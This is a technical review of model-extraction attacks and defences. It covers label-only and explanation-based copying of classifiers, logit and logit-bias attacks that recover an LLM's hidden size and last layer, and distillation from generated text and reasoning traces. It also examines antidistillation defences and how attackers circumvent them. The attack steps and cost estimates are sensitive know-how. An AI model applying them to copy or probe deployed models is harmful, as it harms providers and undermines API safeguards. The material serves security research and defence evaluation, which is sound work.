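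This may also explain why Atli and colleagues found such large losses. Their attacker sent photographs mostly unrelated to the target's task, and a target is likely to spread its probability more widely across classes for such images than for images from its own training set. However, networks can also be overconfident on unfamiliar images, and the two studies also used different surrogates. An experiment that changed only the query images would show whether they explain the difference.

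### Why labels slow extraction but don't stop it

Fidelity depends only on labels, so an attacker with enough labels for well-chosen inputs can reach high fidelity without seeing any scores. The provider can't withhold the labels because its customers use the service to get them.

Labels do make each query less productive, because a small change to an input alters the scores but seldom the label.

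*SoK* (2026), a survey by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday of attacks that use explanations (not the 2023 taxonomy with the same short title), reports a theoretical result by Milli and colleagues on extraction from labels. To recover a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden ReLU units, an attacker who sees only labels needs a number of queries at least proportional to d·h. This is roughly because the network has about d·h weights and a label from two classes carries at most one bit. For small images with 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, d·h is 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The result is a lower bound and doesn't show that an attack with that many queries would work. But published attacks often use more queries than that, so the bound should give a provider little reassurance.

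Moshruba and Parsa ran label-only attacks with up to 102,400 queries, 100 real starting images, and a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. Against ordinary networks, the best of their four attacks reached 98.4% fidelity on handwritten digits, 80.7% on images of clothing, and 30.7% on CIFAR-10. On digits, one attack reached almost 90% after 800 queries.

The low figure for CIFAR-10 is probably due to the query images, not the labels. Pal and colleagues' attacker queried real photographs and reached almost 77% with labels alone, though the two targets differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

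Attackers with no real images rely more heavily on scores. In data-free extraction, training a generator requires estimating how the target's output would change if an image changed slightly, which the attack does by comparing scores for nearly identical images. According to *SoK*, one such attack, DFME, took 20 million queries with full scores to reach 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With only labels, this estimate would be useless, so the attacker would have to get slopes from another source, such as the surrogate, as in the rule of Papernot and colleagues.

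### Explanations as an extra output

When a service explains its answers, the explanations can give away more than the scores do.

A gradient explanation lists how fast the score p changes as each input changes. For the logistic regression above, these slopes are p(1 − p) times the weights. At (0, 0), the target would return a score of 0.622 and slopes of 0.470 and −0.235. Dividing the slopes by 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.235, gives w = (2, −1), and the score gives b = 0.5. One query therefore recovers parameters that would take three queries with scores alone, or d + 1 queries in a model with d inputs.

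Gradients also greatly reduce the number of queries needed to extract a neural network. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, Milli and colleagues' analysis shows a reduction from at least d·h queries to about h·log h, under certain independence assumptions. With 784 pixels and 100 hidden units, that is a few hundred queries instead of 78,400, again leaving out constants. In their experiments, a surrogate for a small digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, so the attacker did not receive less data despite making fewer queries.

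Gradients also reduce the queries an attacker needs when it has no images. The MEGEX attack matched DFME's 81.13% on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, because it could read the gradients directly instead of estimating them. But the gain depends on how the provider calculates the explanation. Two methods that smooth or average the gradients helped the attacker on images of clothing and house numbers, but were less effective on CIFAR-10.

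A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered version of the input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income, which the model would have approved. It gives the attacker a second example on the other side of the decision boundary, usually close to it. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used these explanations to copy small networks that predict income, reoffending and credit card default. They compared this with an attack that used predictions alone and many more queries. The table gives fidelity for an attacker who knew the target's architecture.

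| Task | Predictions alone | Counterfactuals, 250 queries | Counterfactuals, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| Reoffending | 71.4% (1,192 queries) | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| Credit card default | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 97.9% | 98.6% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the attack with predictions alone was weak. Its surrogate for income was 76.06% accurate, and about 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. Its surrogate for default was 77.86% accurate, and about 78% of those customers didn't default. Both surrogates may have learned little more than to predict the most common class. For reoffending, trying several other architectures raised the fidelity of the attack with predictions alone from 71.4% to 85.0%. Each counterfactual query also returns an extra labelled example, so 250 queries give the attacker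 500 examples, split evenly between the two classes.

An attacker who receives counterfactuals still needs suitable queries. On the income data, an attacker who knew only the separate distribution of each feature reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. One who picked inputs uniformly from the whole input space reached 84% to 86%.

An attack called DTMEA provides a cleaner test, and *SoK* singles it out because it compares predictions with and without explanations in a single design. The explanations, which were maps of the features that most influenced each answer, raised the surrogate's accuracy by 1.25 points on digits and 1.53 on clothing, but by 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. Another attack, AUTOLYCUS, uses the importance of each feature to choose its next query. This worked on several tabular datasets but not on images, where the features were individual pixels.

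If a provider turns off explanations, an attacker can still approximate them from the target's ordinary predictions. According to the survey, these approximations preserved part of the gain in one attack. A service may also run its model many times to produce one explanation, so a provider that counts this as one query will underestimate both its own costs and how much it has revealed.

### Altering the scores

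A provider can also return false scores with a true label. ADS-C, Ullah and Khojasteh's defence, adapts a method designed for language models called antidistillation sampling. It works in four steps:

1. The provider trains a small network as a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate, and calculates which change to its weights would make it disagree more with the target.
2. It stores two versions of this network, one moved slightly in that direction and one moved slightly the opposite way.
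3. For each query, it compares the two versions. A class that is more probable in the worse version gets a positive value Δ, because a surrogate that learns to favour this class should get worse.
4. It adds λ·Δ to the logarithm of the target's probability for each class, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength.

Without a limit on λ, this often changes the top class. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the target's own accuracy by 12.2 points and the surrogate's by only 5.9. ADS-C therefore calculates a separate limit for each query:

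λ(x) = the smallest value of (gapⱼ − m) / cⱼ, kept between 0 and λ

Here gapⱼ is the log probability of the top class minus that of class j, and cⱼ is Δ for class j minus Δ for the top class. Only classes with a positive cⱼ count, since the gap doesn't shrink for the others. The margin m, usually 0.05, keeps the top class slightly ahead.

Suppose the target returns the four animal scores below, the requested λ is 1, and Δ has the illustrative values in the third column.

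| Class | True score | Δ | Limit on λ | Score with λ = 1 | Score with ADS-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7134 | 0 | | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Lynx | 0.2209 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Dog | 0.0561 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Fox | 0.0096 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

At full strength, the answer would change to "fox". ADS-C reduces λ to 0.71, so the answer is still "cat", but a surrogate trained on these scores would learn that the animal is almost as likely to be a fox.

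The table below gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent when Ullah and Khojasteh set the requested λ to 3.

| Dataset | True scores | ADS-C scores | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44 | 51.80 | 81.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34 | 29.95 | 47.01 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.84 | 34.51 | not reported |

Fidelity fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100.

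These falls affect only an attacker who trains on the altered scores. ADS-C always returns the correct top class, so an attacker can train on labels alone and get the same surrogate as if there were no defence. On both CIFAR datasets, labels were as good as true scores, so an attacker who switches loses almost nothing. ADS-C is then no stronger than an API that returns only labels, although it may still work against attackers who don't know it is there.

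Ullah and Khojasteh say that honest users lose nothing, but this is true only for users who read just the top class. A clinic that sends every diagnosis with a confidence below 90% to a doctor would find the altered scores useless. Ullah and Khojasteh use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the scores change. It is zero when the returned scores equal the true ones and grows as they move apart. It is 0.45 in the animal example and averages 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100 at the strength they recommend. With a label-only API, users who need confidence scores would at least know they had none.

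The defence always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. Defences that rely on randomness lack this protection. Moshruba and Parsa's spiking networks, for example, return randomly varying labels. When the attacker queried each digit image once, only 1.9% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Taking the most common of five answers per image raised this to 12.0%, close to the 11.4% for an ordinary network. Fidelity on test images stayed at 90%, compared with 96% for the ordinary network, so something besides the random labels also made the spiking network harder to copy.

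An attacker might still learn to estimate the changes ADS-C makes and subtract them. Ullah and Khojasteh leave this question to future work, and they tested only small images.

A provider can only hurt an attacker who uses labels by returning some wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit on λ for a random 10% of inputs. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a surrogate trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%, and the service's accuracy fell by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate lost 8.5 points and the service lost 7.9.

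## How much do the outputs of a language model give away?

A language model's output scores can reveal its last layer, but no published attack has used them to recover the rest of a large model. An attacker who wants a working copy has to train a surrogate on text the target generates. The surrogate usually learns more if that text includes the target's reasoning than if it contains only answers.

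A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, each time it writes one. From most to least detailed, an API might return:

| Output | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Full logits | A raw score for every token in the vocabulary, at every step |
| Top log-probabilities | The log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, perhaps 5 or 20, at every step |
| Text with a reasoning trace | The answer and the working that the model wrote before it |
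| Text with a summary | The answer and a short account of the working |
| Text alone | The answer |

The order is only rough. A trace of several thousand words may teach a surrogate more than precise scores for a one-word answer.

### Why logits reveal a model's size

Before choosing a token, the model condenses everything it has read into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector v. Its last layer is a matrix of weights W, with one row for each token and h columns. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

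z = W · v

The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, it had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens. Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, and an attacker sends it three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A, v = (1, 2) | Logit, prompt B, v = (3, 1) | Logit, prompt C, v = (2, −1) |
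|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| lynx | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees the logits but not W or v. In every row, the logit for C equals B's logit minus A's. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B, because every pair of numbers is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The *rank* of a set of columns is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at two no matter how many prompts the attacker sends, which shows that the hidden vector has two numbers.

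*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) both described this attack in March 2024. With real models, rounding errors prevent the columns from being exact mixtures. The researchers therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far the logits extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On five of six open models, Carlini and colleagues came within one of the true hidden size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

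The logits also reveal most of the information about W. Columns A and B together equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, which contains the two hidden vectors. No number of queries can remove this uncertainty completely, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden vectors by its inverse leaves every logit the same. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow the uncertainty down to a rotation or reflection, because the model's final normalization step places hidden vectors on a sphere. The paper also looks one layer deeper, where it detects a narrow point in the network but does not recover the weights.

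Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. They also see no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, which cannot produce answers without the rest of the network.

### From a few log-probabilities to full logits

The APIs they attacked returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not full logits, but let customers set a *logit bias*, a number that the API adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Suppose "cat" is the most likely token and the attacker gives "fox" a bias of 20. If the log-probability of "fox" is now 13 higher than that of "cat", it would have been 7 lower without the bias. Each query can compare four tokens with "cat", so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To find only the hidden size h, the attacker needs slightly more than h tokens instead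 of the whole vocabulary.

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes but asked them not to publish two.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
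| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Their plausible but unconfirmed guess was that the true hidden size is 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would raise the measured rank.

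Outputs an attacker has already collected can also reduce the number of queries needed for later ones. In the tiny model, an attacker who has columns A and B and learns that a new prompt gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 1 can calculate the other two logits, 5 for "fox" and 7 for "lynx". For a model with 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, this reduces the number of queries needed for a full output from about 25,000 to about 1,000. Collecting the first 4,096 outputs takes roughly 100 million queries, so an attacker with no other use for them would have to collect about 4,300 more outputs before the method saved queries overall.

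Here the attacker reuses stored outputs rather than a surrogate model, and the saving applies only when those outputs are full scores. The stored outputs remain useful as long as the provider doesn't change the last layer, even if it changes a hidden prompt or the earlier layers. One attacker could also collect the outputs and share them with others.

### How providers responded

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still set a bias on tokens. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five log-probabilities.

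Removing the bias setting would be more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, although Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as temperature, might also leak logits. But customers use the setting to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers supply a list of forbidden tokens instead.

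The prices above are therefore historical. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which return the full final answer but only a summary of the reasoning. Some APIs still give access to scores. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats a limited set of top logits as what a standard API exposes, and reports that even the top 20 can reveal details of the input that the question did not ask about. This leaks information about the input but does not help anyone copy the model.

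### Copying from text alone

An attacker who receives only a model's text outputs can still train a surrogate on them. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six methods of training a surrogate this way, each with 1,000 queries. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the surrogate began as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | How the surrogate trains | Accuracy | Similarity to target | Repetition |
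|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | On the target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | On short answers cut out of the target's text | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | On full answers, including answers to follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | By learning to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| LoRD | By repeatedly comparing its own answers with the target's | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
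| GAD | Against a second network that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Accuracy is the average score over six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Since two long answers are almost never identical, the benchmark measures fidelity by how similar their meanings are, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated texts score about 0. It measures output quality by repetition, the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones. No attack did best on all three measures.

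Raising the query budget from 100 to 10,000 did not reliably improve results. Accuracy stayed near 61% for SeqKD and SODA, but fell from 61.68% to 56.30% for Model Leeching and from 59.88% to 57.69% for QEDKS. SeqKD's similarity score also fell, from 0.343 to 0.139, and its repetition rose from 0.12 to 0.46.

These accuracies probably reflect what the surrogate could do before the attack. It was a capable model from the same family as the target, and with 100 queries SeqKD updated its weights at most four times. The benchmark does not report the untrained surrogate's accuracy, so readers can use it to rank the attacks but not to tell how much ability any of them extracted.

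Even the ranking of the methods depends on the models. With a Qwen target and a surrogate without instruction training, QEDKS reached 63.34% accuracy, compared with 57.62% for SeqKD. QEDKS also used twice as many training passes and a learning rate ten times as high, so its higher accuracy may not come from its choice of queries.

The benchmark tests ten defences, and most did poorly:

- **Detecting suspicious queries.** Two of three detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which follow recognisable templates. None flagged more than 5% of SeqKD's batches, which came from a pool of ordinary prompts and test questions.
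- **Marking the answers.** Three methods hide a statistical signal in the text so that the provider can recognise a surrogate trained on it. The signals rarely survived training. One detector gave very strong evidence of a mark (p ≈ 0.00000003) for a surrogate trained on unmarked answers, which could lead to a false accusation.
- **Comparing finished models.** This method gave two of the three extracted surrogates lower scores than all four unrelated models.

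Three other methods alter the answers to make them less useful for training. They are easier to judge alongside the research on reasoning traces.

The benchmark trains fresh surrogates, so it does not test reuse. SODA is a partial exception because it starts from SeqKD's surrogate, but both train on the same query set. Testing reuse across query sets would require little new data, because the 1,000 queries drawn from the pool are also the first 1,000 of the 10,000. A researcher could continue training the 1,000-query surrogate on the answers to the other 9,000 queries and compare it with the existing surrogate trained from scratch on all 10,000.

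### What a reasoning trace adds

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. If the question is 37 × 48, a surrogate learns one fact from the answer, 1,776. A trace with the steps 37 × 50 = 1,850 and 1,850 − 74 = 1,776 also shows a method that works for other numbers.

Providers often omit or summarize traces for this reason, according to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). An attacker can try to fill in the missing traces with Trace Inversion, a method described in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). The attacker uses the outputs of a model whose traces are visible to train a second model that reconstructs a trace from a question and answer, with or without a summary. The second model then writes traces for the target's answers.

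According to *TraceForge* (2026), surrogates learned more from these invented traces than from answers alone, and in some settings more than from the original traces. Results on coding were weaker, possibly because of differences in style and format. If invented traces can work better than the originals, part of a trace's value must come from having clear steps that the surrogate can learn, whoever wrote them. *TraceForge* trains its trace-writing model on traces from the surrogate's model family.

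### Altering the traces

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning can try to make it harder to learn from. Antidistillation sampling, which Ullah and Khojasteh adapted for classifier scores, was designed for this purpose. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, make the same kind of adjustment before the model picks each token. They add λ · Δ to the token's temperature-scaled log-probability, where

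Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

Here θ denotes the weights of the provider's stand-in for the surrogate, g is the direction of change in θ that increases the stand-in's errors fastest on a set of test problems, and ε is a very small number.

Δ estimates how far training on the token would push the weights along g. Calculating this separately for each token would be far too slow, but running the small network once with each set of weights gives Δ for the whole vocabulary.

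Suppose the target gives "so" a probability of 60%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 10%, at a temperature of 1. If λ · Δ is −0.5, 0.5 and 0 for these tokens, in that order, the probabilities become 38%, 52% and 10%. A reader would hardly notice this change, but the favoured token is not guaranteed to make sense.

In one experiment, Savani and colleagues made the surrogate perform worse after training on the target's traces than before, while the target still answered 70% of problems correctly. Raising the temperature alone had this effect only when it also cut the target's accuracy to 20%.

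Measuring only accuracy misses much of the harm that defences against distillation do to honest users, who may also want to read the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling often produces reasoning traces that are ungrammatical, contain nonsense tokens and get stuck in loops. Another defence, DOGe, makes traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the answer is correct but the reasoning switches between languages or breaks into fragments. A customer checking a medical or legal answer could not rely on such a trace.

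All three papers that raise the problem of readability or lost information propose gentler methods. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* rewrites the trace while trying to keep its content, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* considers which sentences matter most to the model's reasoning. Both report that their altered traces still make surrogates worse.

How well such defences work may also depend on how the attacker trains the surrogate. The table shows how many percentage points the surrogate's accuracy changed when *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* applied three such defences to the Qwen target.

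| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine changes is larger than about a point. The test may underestimate the defences, because the target answered mostly general requests instead of writing long mathematical traces, and SeqKD involved so little training that there was little improvement for the defences to prevent.

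### When the attacker keeps training

Javaheri and colleagues object that these evaluations stop too early, because a serious attacker would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works only if some attempts succeed, so distillation can be useful if it makes the model succeed occasionally, even when it barely improves ordinary test scores.

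Their measure of this is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A surrogate that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 96% for a surrogate that succeeds on 5%. Both would do badly with only one attempt, but reinforcement learning has far more successes to learn from with the second surrogate.

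In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when k was large, but reinforcement learning nearly always gave higher accuracy. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy, so the distilled weights were a better starting point than those of the original public model. However, the later training needed no new answers from the target, so this result provides little evidence about reusing a surrogate between query sets.

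Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the target's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the surrogate did worse after distillation, but after reinforcement learning it almost caught up with one distilled from an undefended target and did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. At the highest strength, the surrogate did not recover, but the target was also a very bad teacher. They think even a 10% loss would be too much for most providers.

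Releasing only summaries of the traces protected the target no better. The researchers used a weak public model to expand the target's summaries and answers into full traces. In a test with an open target, a surrogate trained on these traces did worse than one trained on the originals, but the two performed almost equally well after both went through reinforcement learning. The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden traces the researchers obtained through a separate attack for comparison. They could not make this comparison for Gemini Flash 3.6 because Google had already blocked that attack.

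These results come from surrogates with at most 3 billion parameters working on mathematics. For summaries, the main comparison also leaves out the easiest of the three tests, where surrogates trained on expanded traces sometimes forgot more. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can check the answers, so altered traces might still protect skills that are harder to grade. Summaries can also keep memorised passwords and other secrets in a trace from reaching users.

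### Imitation and ability

A surrogate can match the target on every training query without acquiring the target's knowledge. One trained only on the answers to single-digit multiplications could memorise all 81 and still fail on 37 × 48. Many procedures fit the same answers, and training does not favour the target's unless the queries rule out the others. A surrogate may also pick up the target's tone and layout, which appear in every answer, more easily than knowledge that appears in only a few.

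The text-only benchmark shows that a surrogate's similarity to its target is not always a guide to its accuracy. As QEDKS's budget grew from 100 to 10,000 queries, its surrogate's answers stayed just as similar to the target's, but its accuracy fell by two points. At 1,000 queries, Model Leeching had nearly the best accuracy but the least similar answers. Gains can also be limited to particular tasks. Of the six attacks, GAD scored highest on school mathematics, at 86.05%, but it scored only 35.10% on a broad test of academic subjects, compared with 58.64% for SeqKD.

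Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, distinguish copying one skill, such as coding, from copying general ability, which requires queries from many fields and usually many more of them. Either kind of copy may lose some of the target's behaviour. Savani and colleagues note that distilled models often fail to inherit safe behaviour, such as resisting attempts to bypass their rules.

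The best evidence that real ability transfers is the rise in pass@k that Javaheri and colleagues found. Their surrogates could solve new problems that they had previously been very unlikely to solve, and they kept an advantage after reinforcement learning. Copying the target's style would not explain these gains. The result shows that a surrogate can learn more than the answers it saw. But the training and test problems were all mathematical, so it does not show that a surrogate acquires the target's abilities in other subjects.

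The benchmark cannot settle this either, because its query pool includes questions from the training sets of five of its six tests. The sixth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but the benchmark gives no score for the untrained surrogate, so we cannot tell whether any attack improved on it. A better test would query the target on one subject and measure the surrogate on that subject and several others, both before and after training it on the outputs. It would also show what an attacker could expect from reusing a surrogate trained on mathematics when the next batch of queries is about law.

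## Is a reused surrogate worth more or less when the target returns only labels?

When the target returns only labels, the first surrogate usually learns less than it would from scores, so the attacker has less to carry over to the next query set. But many labels are easy to predict, and the attacker learns almost nothing from them, so a surrogate that can pick out the unpredictable ones becomes more useful. No published experiment seems to show which effect is larger.

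### How much to expect from one label

Suppose the target has two classes and always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose also that the surrogate is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a class a probability of 90%, the target agrees 90% of the time. The information the attacker can expect from a label is then the entropy of the surrogate's prediction:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

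Uncertainty selection ranks inputs by the surrogate's confidence in its answer. A label to which the surrogate gave probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a label the surrogate considered unlikely yields more than one it expected.

| Surrogate's confidence | Bits if the target agrees | Bits if it disagrees | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
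| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

A query at 50% confidence is therefore worth about twelve at 99%.

The benefit of using the surrogate to select queries depends on how good it already is. Suppose an early surrogate is 50% confident on half of a pool of 10,000 inputs and 90% confident on the rest. A random query yields 0.73 bits on average and a selected one yields 1 bit, only 1.4 times as much. Later, the surrogate is 50% confident on 1,000 inputs and 99% confident on the other 9,000. A random query now yields 0.17 bits on average, so a selected one yields almost six times as much. Label-only output therefore delays the point at which the surrogate becomes useful for selecting queries, but makes it valuable for that purpose afterwards.

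Unlike labels, scores remain useful when the surrogate can already predict the target's label, unless the target is so confident that its scores add nothing to the label. The surrogate may predict with high confidence that the target will return "cat" but be unable to predict whether the score will be 0.91 or 0.97.

These figures overstate how much an attacker gains from selected queries. A hundred near-identical images at 50% confidence might yield little more than one bit in total. The information may also concern inputs the attacker doesn't care about.

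A surrogate that is confident and wrong causes a worse problem. Suppose it is 99% confident on 300 of the 10,000 inputs, but the target returns a different label for all of them. Each of those labels would yield 6.64 bits, but the attacker expects only 0.08 and ranks those inputs last. A thousand random queries would include about 30 of them, while a thousand selected for uncertainty would include none, as long as the surrogate was less confident on at least 1,000 other inputs. Training on labels may make this problem more likely because it treats every answer as certain. The attacker can guard against it by making some queries at random, or by training several surrogates and checking where they disagree.

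Random errors in the target's labels also reduce how much information each query yields. If the provider flips 10% of labels at random, even a query at 50% confidence yields only 0.53 bits.

### When choosing queries pays

The contrast between labels and scores is sharpest for a linear classifier. With exact scores, d + 1 random queries recover a model with d inputs, so a surrogate has nothing to add. With labels, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, cite results that put the number of queries at roughly d/ε if the attacker picks them at random and d · log(1/ε) if the attacker chooses them well. Here ε is the share of inputs on which the copy may disagree with the target. For 64 inputs, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers are:

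| Fidelity wanted | Random labels | Chosen labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 640 | 213 | 3 |
| 99% | 6,400 | 425 | 15 |

As in the entropy calculation, choosing queries well matters more as the surrogate improves. The smaller number of queries depends on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin as the standard case of large savings, so the savings may be smaller for other models.

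Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that $0.09 of queries at Amazon's prices would extract most linear classifiers from labels alone. Random errors in the labels raised the estimate to $3.65. They also modified an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that repeatedly retrains a surrogate and uses it to choose queries. They reported improvements of 5 to 224 times on kernel SVMs, which can have curved boundaries. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used labels alone to copy small neural networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and reached over 98% agreement.

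For larger networks, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* comes closest to testing both effects. The table shows fidelity in percent after 10,000 queries. The selected columns use whichever rule did best.

| Target's task | Random queries, labels | Selected queries, labels | Selected queries, scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.64 | 95.80 | 98.61 |
| Clothing | 62.36 | 73.51 | 82.13 |
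| CIFAR-10 | 63.75 | 64.20 | 77.29 |
| Traffic signs | 67.72 | 72.71 | 86.90 |

The last two columns show how much worse a surrogate is when it learns from labels instead of scores. An attacker with only labels needed about 25,000 selected queries on CIFAR-10 and 30,000 on traffic signs to match the surrogate trained on 10,000 queries with scores. A label-only attacker who stopped after 10,000 queries would therefore have a much worse surrogate to reuse.

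The table can't show whether selection helps more with labels than with scores, because the researchers didn't test random queries with scores. On clothing, selection added 11 points with labels. A smaller gain with scores would mean the surrogate's guidance is more valuable when the target returns only labels, and a larger gain would mean it is less valuable. Testing random queries with scores would take little effort.

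### Training on slopes without scores

The LeBA attack, whose trained surrogate reduced the queries needed on new photographs, could not work in its present form if the target returned only labels. It trains the surrogate on how much a small change to an image shifts the target's log score, but the label stays the same unless the change moves the image across the decision boundary.

If a change to the input leaves the label the same, treating each label as a score of 1 would make the difference in scores zero. Training on that difference would train the surrogate to keep its score constant where the target's score actually varies. If the change crosses the decision boundary, the score for the original class would become 0, whose logarithm is not finite. Yang and colleagues, who developed LeBA, leave label-only access out of scope.

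Suya and colleagues expected their hybrid attack to help when the target returns less detail, but did not test this. They reasoned that adversarial examples made on local models are good starting points for a search whatever the target returns. This reasoning applies equally to a local model that has never trained on the target's answers, so it provides little evidence about reuse. They tuned their local models using only the target's labels, but the searches that produced the images relied on scores.

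An attacker who sees only labels can measure distances to the boundary instead. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, start from an image, move in a fixed direction and find the distance at which the label changes. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes smoothly with the direction, so it has a slope. But measuring each distance takes a binary search of about ten queries, so comparing two directions takes about twenty, whereas comparing two scores takes two.

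Another method needs fewer queries, only one per comparison. If the boundary lies at distance 5 in one direction, the attacker queries the point at distance 5 in a slightly different direction. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in that direction, and if not, it is farther. This gives the sign of the slope but not its size.

Ma and colleagues use surrogates to suggest directions to test. With their formulas, we can compare how much a suggestion helps with and without exact slopes. Suppose the attacker tests 20 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and the surrogate's suggestion has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the true slope, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The table gives the approximate similarity between the attacker's final estimate and the true slope.

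| What each query reveals | 20 random directions | 19 random directions and the surrogate's |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slope in that direction | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Sign only | 0.06 | 0.13 |

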